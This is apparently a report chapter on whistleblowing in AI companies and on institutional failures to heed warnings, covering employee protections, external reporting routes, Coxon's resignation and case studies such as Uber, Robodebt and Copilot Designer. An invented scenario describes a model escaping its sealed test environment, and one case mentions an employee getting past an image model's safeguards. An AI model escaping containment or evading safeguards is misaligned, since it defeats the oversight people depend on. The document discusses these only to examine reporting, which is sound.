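Koch and two co-authors argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it. The argument is hasty, since a company can invite evaluators in and still decide what its staff may tell them. But staff need to know what the company has decided, and those who remain have reason to be cautious whatever OpenAI's motive was. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that on 31 October twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect whistleblowers and to maintain a pause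 on models until there was independent oversight.

### Written rules on talking to outside evaluators

Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would also help the company, because it is much easier to discipline someone for breaking a written rule than for crossing a line that nobody had drawn. A good set of rules would contain the following:

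- **What staff may share.** They can give an approved evaluator test results, incident logs and their own opinion of both. They need permission to share model designs, weights or customer data.
- **Who gives permission, and how fast.** A named person answers within one working day. A written answer protects the employee from discipline if she follows it.
- **Which tools to use.** The company provides an encrypted system that keeps messages for a fixed period, so that neither side has to reconstruct them later.
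- **Private conversations.** Evaluators can speak to staff without a manager present, and managers may not ask what anyone said.
- **What the rules do not restrict.** Staff can report to a public authority or consult a lawyer without telling the company.
- **When the rules start.** The company does not punish conduct that it tolerated before it published them.

### Independent review before a dismissal

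A company should get an independent review before it dismisses anyone who has raised a safety concern in the past two years or who works with outside evaluators. The reviewer could be an outside employment lawyer who reports to a committee of directors and does no other work for the company. If the company fears a leak, it can cut off the employee's access to its systems at once and suspend her on full pay during the review.

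The company first gives the employee the charge in writing, with the rule she allegedly broke and the evidence. It can remove the names of witnesses. She has five working days to reply, and the reviewer has another five to answer these questions:

1. Did a written rule forbid the conduct, and did she know about it?
2. Who started the investigation, and did they know about her concern?
3. Has the company investigated and punished other people for similar conduct?
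4. Would it dismiss her if she had never raised the concern?

If the reviewer doubts that the company would have dismissed the employee even if she had not reported a concern, only the directors can approve the dismissal, by a recorded vote. The employee receives the reasons in writing and may publish them. This lets the company protect her privacy by staying silent in public without leaving others to guess why she was dismissed.

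An employee who expects to be dismissed could raise a concern just to delay the dismissal, but the delay is only ten working days, and a well-founded charge against the employee should survive the review. A 40-hour review at $500 an hour would cost $20,000, much less than a lawsuit. The reviewer's report would also give the company much of the evidence that a court would later demand.

Searches of personal phones need a separate rule. California generally forbids employers from asking for access to personal messages, except for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. Even a justified search may reveal that an employee has contacted a regulator or a lawyer. An outside examiner should therefore do the search, look only for the information the company believes has leaked, and pass on nothing else.

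### Checks on reporters' careers

An employer can also punish someone slowly, with duller projects, a poor rating or a smaller grant of shares. OpenAI's policy allows for a check 30 to 45 days after some misconduct cases, which is too early to catch this kind of retaliation. Pay reviews usually happen once a year, so a company should follow a whistleblower's career through at least two of them.

Every three months, the officer who handled the report should compare the reporter's rating, pay, share grants and projects with her own record before the report and with those of four or five colleagues in similar jobs. The officer can request the same data for 20 people to avoid revealing who the reporter is. A single bad rating proves little, because ratings vary from year to year, but the officer should ask the manager for the work on which it is based before the company sets the reporter's pay.

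Checks for retaliation should continue if the whistleblower leaves the company. The company can agree to limit every former employee's reference to job title and dates of employment, unless the person asks for more, and can forbid managers to add anything by phone.

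## Taking a concern outside the organisation

An employee may take a concern outside the company because it rejected her report, or because she never trusted the company enough to make one. Mistakes are harder to undo outside, since she can't take back a document once a journalist or a rival has read it. She should therefore settle a few things before she contacts anyone.

### The decisions and their order

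An employee who is considering taking a concern outside the organisation should first see her own lawyer, not one of the company's. AIWI recommends independent advice even before an internal report if the stakes are high. The lawyer reads her employment contract, her confidentiality agreement and the terms of her shares, and works out which laws cover her concern. If none does, she may still decide to speak, knowing what she could lose.

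Next, the tester in the invented case separates what she saw from what she was told and what she suspected. She saw a model escape in 9 of 40 runs, and she saw that the release report omitted the test. The report's author told her that someone had set up the environment badly. She only suspected that the launch manager wanted to protect his launch date. If she labels each of these correctly, her report stays accurate even if her suspicion is wrong. The model had used a faulty network connection in six of the nine escapes, so the company could easily have discredited her if she had told a newspaper that the model could break out of any sealed environment.

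She can then decide what she wants to happen and choose a recipient who has the power to do it. That choice determines how much she needs to disclose. A regulator looking into the omitted test needs the test's date, the rule that required it and both versions of the release report. The regulator may be able to demand the logs if she explains where they are. A journalist may need to know only that the company dropped a failed test. Neither the regulator nor the journalist needs the commands the model used to get out.

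Her last decision is how to preserve evidence, though she should start a dated record on the day she notices the problem. She can describe what happened in her own words, without technical secrets, and list the names and locations of important files. She should not forward work emails to a private account or open files she has no reason to open, because either could give her employer separate grounds to dismiss her. US courts sometimes excuse an employee who took a few documents directly relevant to her report, but they are much less lenient about bulk copying, so her lawyer should decide whether she takes anything. She should not delete messages either. The researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had used disappearing messages with an outsider, and now they cannot produce those messages to show that they shared nothing confidential.

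### Whether to report inside first

The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to avoid internal channels and points out that company lawyers who receive a complaint have no duty to pass it on to the government. AIWI quotes this warning and cites Kohn and colleagues' finding that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws.

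That figure does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous, because it leaves out everyone who reported without trouble. Suppose 900 whistleblowers report internally, 100 report externally, and employers retaliate against 5% of each group. Internal whistleblowers would make up 45 of the 50 retaliation cases, or 90%, even though both routes were equally risky. A better argument for going outside is that a regulator can often keep a report confidential, and an employer cannot punish someone for a report it does not know about.

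Employers reply that they can act sooner than anyone else. In the invented case, the review board suspended its approval a day after the tester used the company's channel, whereas a regulator might have taken weeks just to obtain the logs. An internal report also gives colleagues a chance to clear up a misunderstanding before it harms anyone, and it leaves a record that the company knew about the concern. The "Right to Warn" letter accepts that staff should use an adequate internal process first, and some laws make it harder to go to the press without first trying another route.

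AIWI suggests that an employee consider how likely senior managers are to be unaware of the problem, and whether her report fits their commercial interests. It also suggests that she find out how the company treated people who spoke up before, and how independent the recipients of her report would be.

Whether an employee should report a concern internally first or go straight to a regulator depends on her situation, since neither rule suits every company. An internal report is sensible if the leaders probably don't know about the problem and would want to fix it. She should go to a regulator first if the people who would receive her report are involved, if they might destroy evidence, or if the law protects her only once she has told an authority. If a release is days away, she may have to do both at once, because the regulator alone is unlikely to act in time.

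### What each recipient can do

| Recipient | What it can do | Limits and risks |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the European AI Office | Demand documents, question the company and impose penalties | Often slow; can act only on the laws it enforces; may not tell her what it did |
| Legislator | Question executives in public, press for hearings and propose laws | Cannot stop a release; may lack technical staff; may use the report for party purposes |
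| Outside evaluator | Judge a technical claim and, with the company's permission, repeat a test | Cannot force the company to do anything; may lose its access; the law rarely protects the employee |
| Journalist | Find other sources, check the story and put pressure on the company | She loses control of the timing and wording; colleagues may guess who spoke; legal protection is weak |
| The public, through a post or open letter | Hear the warning at once and press politicians to respond | Nobody has a duty to investigate; attackers and rivals can read it too; she cannot withdraw it |

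A regulator would be the best choice for the omitted test, because the company may have broken the law and the regulator can demand proof. The European AI Office has an online reporting tool, and California's Attorney General has a web page for whistleblowers. An evaluator is more useful if the dispute is over whether nine escapes in forty runs matter, but the employee needs the company's written permission to share the results. A journalist may be the best remaining option if the authorities have ignored a serious problem, or if the same problem is occurring at several companies and no single regulator oversees them all.

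### Organisations that help insiders

Some employees cannot tell whether they have found a real danger, and the colleagues who could tell them work on the same project. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for insiders in this position. The insider submits a question anonymously through a secure platform and works with AIWI to select independent experts, who answer without learning the company's secrets.

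The tester could ask how to distinguish a model that escaped through its own ability from one that used a faulty network setting. That question does not reveal her employer, the model or the result. An expert might tell her to close the connection and run the test again, which is what the reviewers did in the invented case. But the answer can only be as good as her description, and an expert who never sees the logs cannot confirm that the danger is real. A very specific question could also identify her if it leaked.

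AIWI also connects insiders with specialised non-profits and lawyers who work for free, and offers grants towards legal defence. This help matters most to junior staff and people whose visas depend on their jobs.

Psst, another non-profit, offers a "digital safe" in which technology workers can store what they know. Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*, based on reporting by the news site Rest of World, describes the safe as open to AI workers in any country, including those with little whistleblower protection. Psst encourages workers to add test results, emails or meeting notes, because companies can easily dismiss anonymous claims that lack documents. Psst works with trusted intermediaries who judge whether a report is credible without exposing the person who made it. It can also match reports from different people about the same problem.

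Encryption can hide a worker in Singapore from her employer, but it gives her no legal rights beyond those she has under Singapore's law. She may break her contract by uploading a confidential document, even if nobody else ever opens it. She should therefore ask Psst's lawyers, or her own, what she may store before uploading anything.

### An information escrow with three employees

Matching of this kind is a form of information escrow, in which a third party holds a report and releases it only when conditions set in advance are met. It helps when several people each know something that looks harmless on its own, and none of them wants to be the first to speak.

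Suppose three employees of one developer, unaware of each other's worries, send sealed reports about the same test. The test measures whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

| Employee | What the employee knows | Innocent explanation | When the escrow may open the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, a tester | The model failed the test in February | The team may have repaired the model | One other person reports the test |
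| Dev, an engineer | In March his manager told him to delete the 30 questions with the most dangerous answers | The questions may have been faulty | Two other people report it |
| Marta, a policy adviser | In April the company told a regulator that the model had passed, citing a shorter test than usual | Companies revise their tests | One other person reports it |

Ruth sends her report on 1 March and Dev sends his on 10 April. Ruth has the one match she asked for, but Dev has one and wants two. Notifying Ruth of the match would reveal that someone else has reported before Dev has agreed to that. The escrow should therefore open a group of reports only when everyone in the group has the number of matches they asked for. Marta's report arrives on 2 June, which gives each of them two matches, and the escrow opens all three.

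A lawyer for the escrow then contacts each of them separately and asks whether they still want to go ahead. If they agree, the lawyer combines their evidence into one report to the regulator. The report alleges that the model failed and that the company removed the questions that had caused the failure, then reported a pass. The regulator still has to hear the company's explanation, but it now has a specific allegation and knows which files to demand.

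The escrow does not protect the public while a report is sealed. If the company released the model in May, the warning came too late. Ruth could have reduced this risk by asking the escrow to alert her if her report was still sealed on 1 May, so she could decide whether to report alone. Anyone who sees an immediate danger should not wait for a match.

The matching can also fail. If Ruth uses the model's internal code name and Marta uses its public name, a simple search will not connect them. Matching can also create false confidence if three people who heard the same rumour are counted as three witnesses, so the lawyer has to ask each of them how they know.

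A hostile employer could submit a fake report to find out whether anyone else has complained. The escrow should therefore check who its users are and never introduce them to each other without consent. Even then, the company may recognise Dev from the final report, because few people knew about the deleted questions. Hackers could break into the escrow, and a court might order it to hand over what it holds. A sealed report also may not count as a report to an authority, so if the company dismisses Ruth in April for some other stated reason, her deposit may not protect her legally.

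### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to an Associated Press story that Fortune published as *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). By superintelligence he meant systems with superhuman abilities that could "hack anything" and acquire real power.

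He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press were afraid in private. He thought Anthropic understood the danger but kept racing because it believed nobody else would act responsibly, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that quotes much of the thread. He suggested that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

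Coxon described a general danger and did not allege specific wrongdoing. The passages that the press quoted mention no hidden test, broken rule or particular decision. In *Scoop*, an interview for Axios, Mills (2026) reports that Coxon had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that it would do so later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". His warning would have given a regulator no document to request and no incident to investigate, but he could make it without revealing any secrets.

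Coxon's colleagues could confirm what he had written about their beliefs, and some did so within a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger also admitted the company had no plan yet for preventing this. Hubinger said that the risk from current models was low. These replies are good evidence that people inside Anthropic are afraid, but the 10% figure is one expert's estimate.

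Critics pointed out how briefly Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He told Axios he had been there four months, but other accounts say he joined in July, which would make it about two. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he gained nothing from making the company's technology sound powerful, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Eighteen minutes before his first post, The Wall Street Journal published an article quoting him, so he had clearly planned the announcement with a journalist, as many people do when they leave to make a point.

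A spokesperson defended Anthropic's record, saying that the company has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks (Koopman, 2026, *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*). The company pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and said it wanted the industry as a whole to be able to delay more capable models when needed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

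The posts had 169 million views by then, compared with 6 million for the 2024 resignation of Jan Leike, who had accused OpenAI of neglecting safety. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a broader response in Congress than earlier staff warnings had received, led by Democrats with some Republicans joining. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted his existing bill to require a "kill switch", and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI.

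*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that House leaders showed no such urgency. The House had four working days left before the November elections, and the Speaker planned to use some of that time on a narrow bill about data centres. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them. Later in September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

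The companies did more than Congress, though their commitments were voluntary. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models, and promised outside evaluators a place inside Anthropic. He argued that an extra year or two for safety work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026). Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Amodei's proposed slowdown did not include a halt to training, so he accepted Coxon's account of the danger but not the ban.

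OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models on 25 September. On 29 September six companies signed an accord with President Trump that promised internal controls and outside auditors, although Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. California's governor signed laws on certifying AI evaluators and registering auditors the day after Coxon's posts, so legislators must have written them before the posts.

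It is hard to tell how much of this Coxon caused. Amodei's essay appeared four days after the posts and raised some of the same concerns, but it also discussed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI paused its training after disclosing that its agents had got into government websites, which explains the pause more directly than a resignation at another company. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up. This pause is well short of the temporary ban Coxon had suggested, and Anthropic can end it at any time.

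## Cases in which internal warnings were not acted on

Coxon warned of a disaster that has not happened, but in the five cases below the harm has already occurred. Inquiry reports, lawsuits or the whistleblower's own letters make it possible to trace each warning from person to person. In most of these cases, someone with the power to act received the warning and did not act on it, so the lack of a place to report was rarely the main problem.

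### Uber's self-driving cars

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operations group of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including the unit's head, Eric Meyhofer. He warned that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to The Information, which later published the email. He blamed both the technology and the backup drivers, who sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

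According to The Verge's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving program just days before fatal collision* (2018), Miller wrote that a car was damaged nearly every other day in February, that Uber took two weeks to properly investigate one near collision, and that nobody looked into a car that had mounted the pavement until he raised it. He recommended putting a second person back in every car and argued that Uber could cut its fleet by up to 85% without slowing development, because the cars already collected more than enough data. The only reply he received was his manager's assurance that someone would look into the issues.

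Five days later, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she was walking into the car's path. Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests to avoid radar interference. The driver was streaming a television show on her phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

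The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, but blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for the conditions that allowed it. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

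Several of these findings match Miller's complaints. In autumn 2017 Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on mobile phones, so the company knew about the problem.

Miller criticised the software, which relied partly on machine learning, but his most practical advice concerned how Uber used the cars. A second person in the car might have seen Herzberg, or told the driver to put the phone away. Five days was not long to reorganise a site with 254 drivers, but Uber could have paused the tests while it did so. It stopped testing at every site the day after the crash. The people Miller emailed could presumably have stopped the tests on 13 March, but none of them had the specific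 job of deciding whether the tests were safe enough to continue.

Uber said it included Miller's concerns in the safety review that followed. It resumed autonomous tests on public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. It also created a separate safety department and a procedure called "concern reporting", through which any employee could report a problem and request a halt to testing. This procedure would have helped in Miller's case if it had required someone to answer his request promptly.

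### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2014 the benefits office of the Dutch Tax Administration stopped the childcare benefits of about 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. Officials suspected the agency of fraud. They asked the parents for information and then mishandled much of what followed. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that some parents' objections went unanswered for more than two years. Without the benefit, many of the families could not use childcare.

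Sandra Palmen joined the office in 2016 as a legal coordinator, to advise its management team directly and independently. That December her manager asked her to look at the case, which the office called CAF 11 Hawaii. In early March 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, ruled that the office had broken the rules on stopping benefits. Within days Palmen wrote a memo concluding that the office had behaved reprehensibly. She advised it to change course completely and offer the parents compensation.

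The management team discussed Palmen's memo at an away day on 14 March and set up a working group to look into compensation and talk to the parents' lawyer. But the team did not follow the memo's advice, as the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, noted when it debated the affair. The memo apparently did not reach the head of the Tax Administration that month. Palmen resigned after about half a year in the job, according to Nextens.

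The memo then largely disappeared until June 2019, when it resurfaced inside the ministry. It reached parliament only in November 2020, more than three and a half years after Palmen wrote it. The accountancy firm PwC traced its path in *Reconstructie en tijdlijn van het 'memo Palmen'* (2021) and found that government auditors examining the affair had not received the minutes of the away day. In a March 2020 comment on the auditors' draft, a legal coordinator wrote that the benefits office had rejected Palmen's proposal three years earlier.

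The 300 families were a small part of a larger scandal, in which the state wrongly demanded benefits back from tens of thousands of parents. The Dutch government resigned over it in January 2021. In Tweede Kamer (2020), a set of written questions to ministers, a member of parliament asked whether following Palmen's advice would have prevented a great deal of misery. Her advice would probably have shortened the ordeal for the Eindhoven families, although some of the damage dated from 2014. It is harder to say whether it would have helped the other parents, because her memo covered only one case.

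The benefits office used a self-learning model to choose which applications to check, but a team of fraud investigators picked out the Eindhoven agency, and Palmen's memo was about how officials had treated the parents. The case is relevant to AI because officials may treat people the same way when an automated system flags them as suspicious.

Palmen's managers had asked for her opinion, and she had the expertise and a proper channel to give it, but she had no way to make them answer it in writing or to take it to their superiors. The state has since paid compensation to many parents, and Palmen later became the junior minister responsible for that compensation. Members of parliament then demanded answers from her after lawyers told RTL Nieuws and the newspaper Trouw that parents still could not get the documents behind the decisions in their cases.

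### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was a scheme to recover supposed overpayments from people on welfare. Claimants had to report their income every fortnight, but the tax office had only their annual income, so the government divided that figure evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, a calculation called income averaging.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in a year, all of it in the first 13 fortnights, and claimed benefits in the second half of the year when she had no work. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have earned A$13,000 while on benefits. The department then tells her to repay money she was entitled to, unless she can find old payslips to prove it wrong. The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no machine learning. The error was to treat an average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The official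 summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concludes that the method as used was neither accurate nor lawful.

Government lawyers identified a legal problem with Australia's Robodebt scheme before it began. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits and would run the scheme, drew up the plan in June 2014 without identifying the law as an obstacle. In October it described the plan to the Department of Social Services, which sought its own legal advice. In November, the lawyers advised that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". According to LSJ, an Australian law journal, the royal commission found no evidence that Social Services passed this advice on to Human Services at the time.

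The blog North Coast Voices quotes the commission's finding that Social Services had told Human Services that the plan needed a change in the law. Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, knew this from a briefing. The commission called the budget proposal that followed "a complete reversal of the legal position without explanation". Morrison, who later became prime minister, rejected the findings against him. The scheme started in 2015.

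Later warnings from lawyers also failed to stop the robodebt scheme. Mark Gladman, a senior lawyer at Human Services, told the commission that he had raised concerns in 2017 (InDaily, *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'*, 2023). In September 2017, when the scheme's legality was already in question, lawyers at Social Services sought advice that would justify averaging (Neilson, *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, 2023). The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the department's legal advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get" and found that the in-house legal teams of both departments were compromised.

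The scheme ended only after a lawsuit. Victoria Legal Aid brought a Federal Court case for a claimant, Deanna Amato, which established in November 2019 that Robodebt was unlawful. A year later the government settled a class action, agreeing to repay more than A$751 million and pay A$112 million in compensation to about 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives the current government's count of more than 500,000 victims. That government, led by a party that was in opposition during the scheme, has accepted the commission's recommendations, some only in principle.

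The advice of November 2014 went to the wrong place, or at least to too few places. The later failure was worse, because lawyers whose job was to say whether the scheme was legal looked for a reason to call it legal. An adviser outside both departments, with a duty to decide whether the scheme was legal before the first letter went out, would have been much harder to bypass. The lawyers' position resembled that of an AI developer's legal department that runs a reporting channel and also defends the company.

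### Microsoft's Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer was a Microsoft tool that made pictures from written descriptions, using OpenAI's DALL·E 3 model. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, began testing it on his own initiative in late 2023. His letters, collected in Jones (2024), *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, contain exact dates and recipients, but only his account of events.

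In early December 2023 Jones found a way around some of DALL·E 3's safeguards and reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. He did so, and on 14 December, while the weakness was still unfixed, he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's directors to suspend the model. He also informed Microsoft of the letter. Soon afterwards his manager told him that the legal department demanded he delete it immediately and that an explanation would follow. Jones deleted the letter and asked repeatedly for the explanation over the following month, but never received one.

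On 30 January 2024 he wrote to two senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington state. On 14 February he posted his concerns on an internal forum, where they received more than 70,000 views. He also met senior managers responsible for the product. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. When the company refused, he suggested that it at least warn users and raise the app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". On 6 March he took the matter to Microsoft's board of directors and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Fortune (2024) reported that the commission confirmed it had received his letter but would not comment further.

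Jones's evidence was easy to check. He wrote that the prompt "car accident" had produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of a car, and he gave the directors more than 200 images. SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that the broadcaster CNBC repeated his tests successfully. Before Jones started testing, OpenAI had disclosed that the model tended to sexualise women. He was therefore complaining mainly about the decision to sell a product with a known defect to everyone, including children.

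It is debatable whether these pictures justified withdrawing the tool. But Jones told the Associated Press that ChatGPT, which used the same model, already had safeguards against many of the problems (ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*). If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed many of them without withdrawing the tool.

The link to harm is less certain than in the other cases. In January 2024, sexually explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread online. They reportedly came from a group that shared tricks for getting past the safeguards in Microsoft's tool. Jones called this the type of abuse he had feared, but he did not show that anyone had used the weakness he found. OpenAI said his technique did not get past its safety systems.

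Microsoft said that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had robust internal channels for them. Jones described one of these channels in his letters, an email address for the Office of Responsible AI that forwarded messages to five employees. Senders received no case number and, as far as Jones knew, no promise of a reply by any date. One of the product's senior leaders told him that the office did not forward such reports to the product team. In March, within days of his letters to the directors and the regulator, Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about, including "pro choice", which he had raised internally three weeks before.

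### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, and some saw signs of real danger, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI closed the account but did not contact the police. A spokesperson said the messages had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", The Decoder reports.

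On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar shot her mother and stepbrother at home, then killed an educational assistant and five children aged 12 and 13 at her former school in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed herself. According to The Standard, 27 people were injured.

OpenAI acknowledges that it considered going to the police in 2025 (The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*). Accounts differ on who decided against it. Fortune (2026) reports that the employees themselves did, whereas The Decoder attributes the decision to management. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in September, alleges that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The allegation relies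 on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and no court has yet tested their account.

The remedy depends on what happened. If the employees applied the company's threshold and reluctantly concluded that the case fell short, the threshold was the problem. If executives overruled a clear recommendation, the safety team needed someone independent to appeal to. In either case, the warning concerned what one user might do rather than a fault in the model.

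A lower threshold for reporting users to the police also has drawbacks. Suppose reviewers look at 10,000 accounts with violent messages, and five of the users will go on to attack someone. Even very good reviewers, who recognise nine in ten attackers and wrongly suspect only 2% of everyone else, would report about 200 harmless people along with four or five dangerous ones. Police could probably cope with 200 reports, but they would visit a few people who had only written a short story. Some people would stop confiding in chatbots or decide not to start.

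OpenAI has since conceded that its threshold for referring accounts to the police was too high. After the shooting, it told the police what it knew. It then wrote to the Canadian government that it would refer the same account if it discovered it today, and disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account (*Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account, OpenAI reveals*). Closing the first had therefore not kept her off ChatGPT. Altman apologised to the town in April.

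In September, after the apology, 30 witnesses to the shooting announced new lawsuits. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the lawsuits because it had left mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province wants money for the town's recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

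### Google and Project Maven

Staff at Google changed a company decision in 2018, though not through any reporting channel. Google had a contract with the US Defense Department for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. In March about 4,000 employees signed a letter to executives saying that "Google should not be in the business of war", according to Common Dreams (2018). The Intercept (2018) reports that nearly a dozen employees resigned and more than 700 academics wrote in support. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. She gave the backlash as the main reason, according to The Verge.

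A week later Google published a set of AI principles. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that the company would refuse projects likely to cause overall harm, including many kinds of weapons and surveillance.

Miller and Palmen each wrote to managers who could choose not to reply, but Google's executives could not ignore 4,000 signatures, a series of resignations and daily press coverage. The protest also had a simpler aim than proving a technical danger that managers had missed. Both sides knew what the contract was for, and the staff thought it was wrong. Collective protest suits that kind of dispute, but it would be a poor way to report a failed safety test, because thousands of people would first have to learn about the test.

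The victory did not last. In a 2019 email, Google executive Kent Walker appeared to hedge on whether the company would cut all ties with the project (The Intercept, 2019). On 4 February 2025, Google removed the limits on weapons and surveillance from its principles, and Senator Markey's office complained about the change in a letter to the company. The privacy group EPIC called the new wording vague enough to allow military uses (*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles*, 2025). Google argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should help governments with national security.

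By May 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks. A critic quoted in Fortune (2026) complained that under the deal Google "can't veto usage" and must adjust its safety filters if the government asks. About 600 employees signed a letter of protest, later rising to around 1,000, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's research group. The company had roughly doubled in size since the 2018 protest, so the protesters were a far smaller share of its staff. This time the leadership kept the contract. OpenAI and xAI had already signed similar ones, so engineers who wanted to leave on principle had fewer places to go.

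In 2018, Google staff won a decision and a public promise from the company, but Google remained free to reverse the decision and drop the promise. A pledge that only an outside body could waive would have been more durable, but Google would have been much less likely to sign it.

### Judging a warning without knowing the outcome

These cases are very weak evidence of how often organisations listen to warnings, because all five ended in disaster. Companies might ignore half of all serious warnings or one in a thousand. If Uber had paused its tests on 14 March 2018, Herzberg would probably have crossed the road safely, and no journalist would have looked for Miller's email.

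Knowing the outcome also makes a warning look clearer than it was. Miller's email now reads like a prediction, but when he sent it, Uber's cars had driven more than two million miles without killing anyone. His readers could have taken it for another complaint from a manager who wanted a bigger training budget. The OpenAI employees who debated one violent account in June 2025 did not know that it would be the one that mattered. Large companies produce so many warnings that anyone who reads through their old messages after an accident will find one.

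It is fairer to judge these organisations by how they handled the warning at the time than by what happened later. The test is whether somebody with authority considered the warning, checked the main facts and gave a reason for the decision. Robodebt fails badly, and this judgement doesn't rely on hindsight, because the legal question had already been answered in 2014. Uber also fails, because it promised to look into the warning but did not give a decision. The Dutch managers at least discussed the memo and set up a working group, but they did not answer Palmen's central conclusion. Microsoft's managers met Jones and disagreed with him, which they were entitled to do, but the legal department never explained its order to delete his letter. On the public evidence, OpenAI comes closest to passing, because its staff debated the case and applied a written threshold. Its leaders would do much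 worse if the province proves that they overruled the safety team without good reason.

The features in the last column of the table would have given each warning a better chance of being acted on, but none would have guaranteed the right decision.

| Case | Who received the warning | What failed | Design feature that addresses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Seven executives and lawyers | No follow-up, and nobody with the specific job of deciding whether to pause | A safety manager outside operations who can suspend tests and must reply within a day |
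| Dutch childcare benefits, 2017 | The management team that had asked for advice | No follow-up, and no power for the adviser to go higher | Written reasons for rejecting legal advice, with a copy to the head of the organisation |
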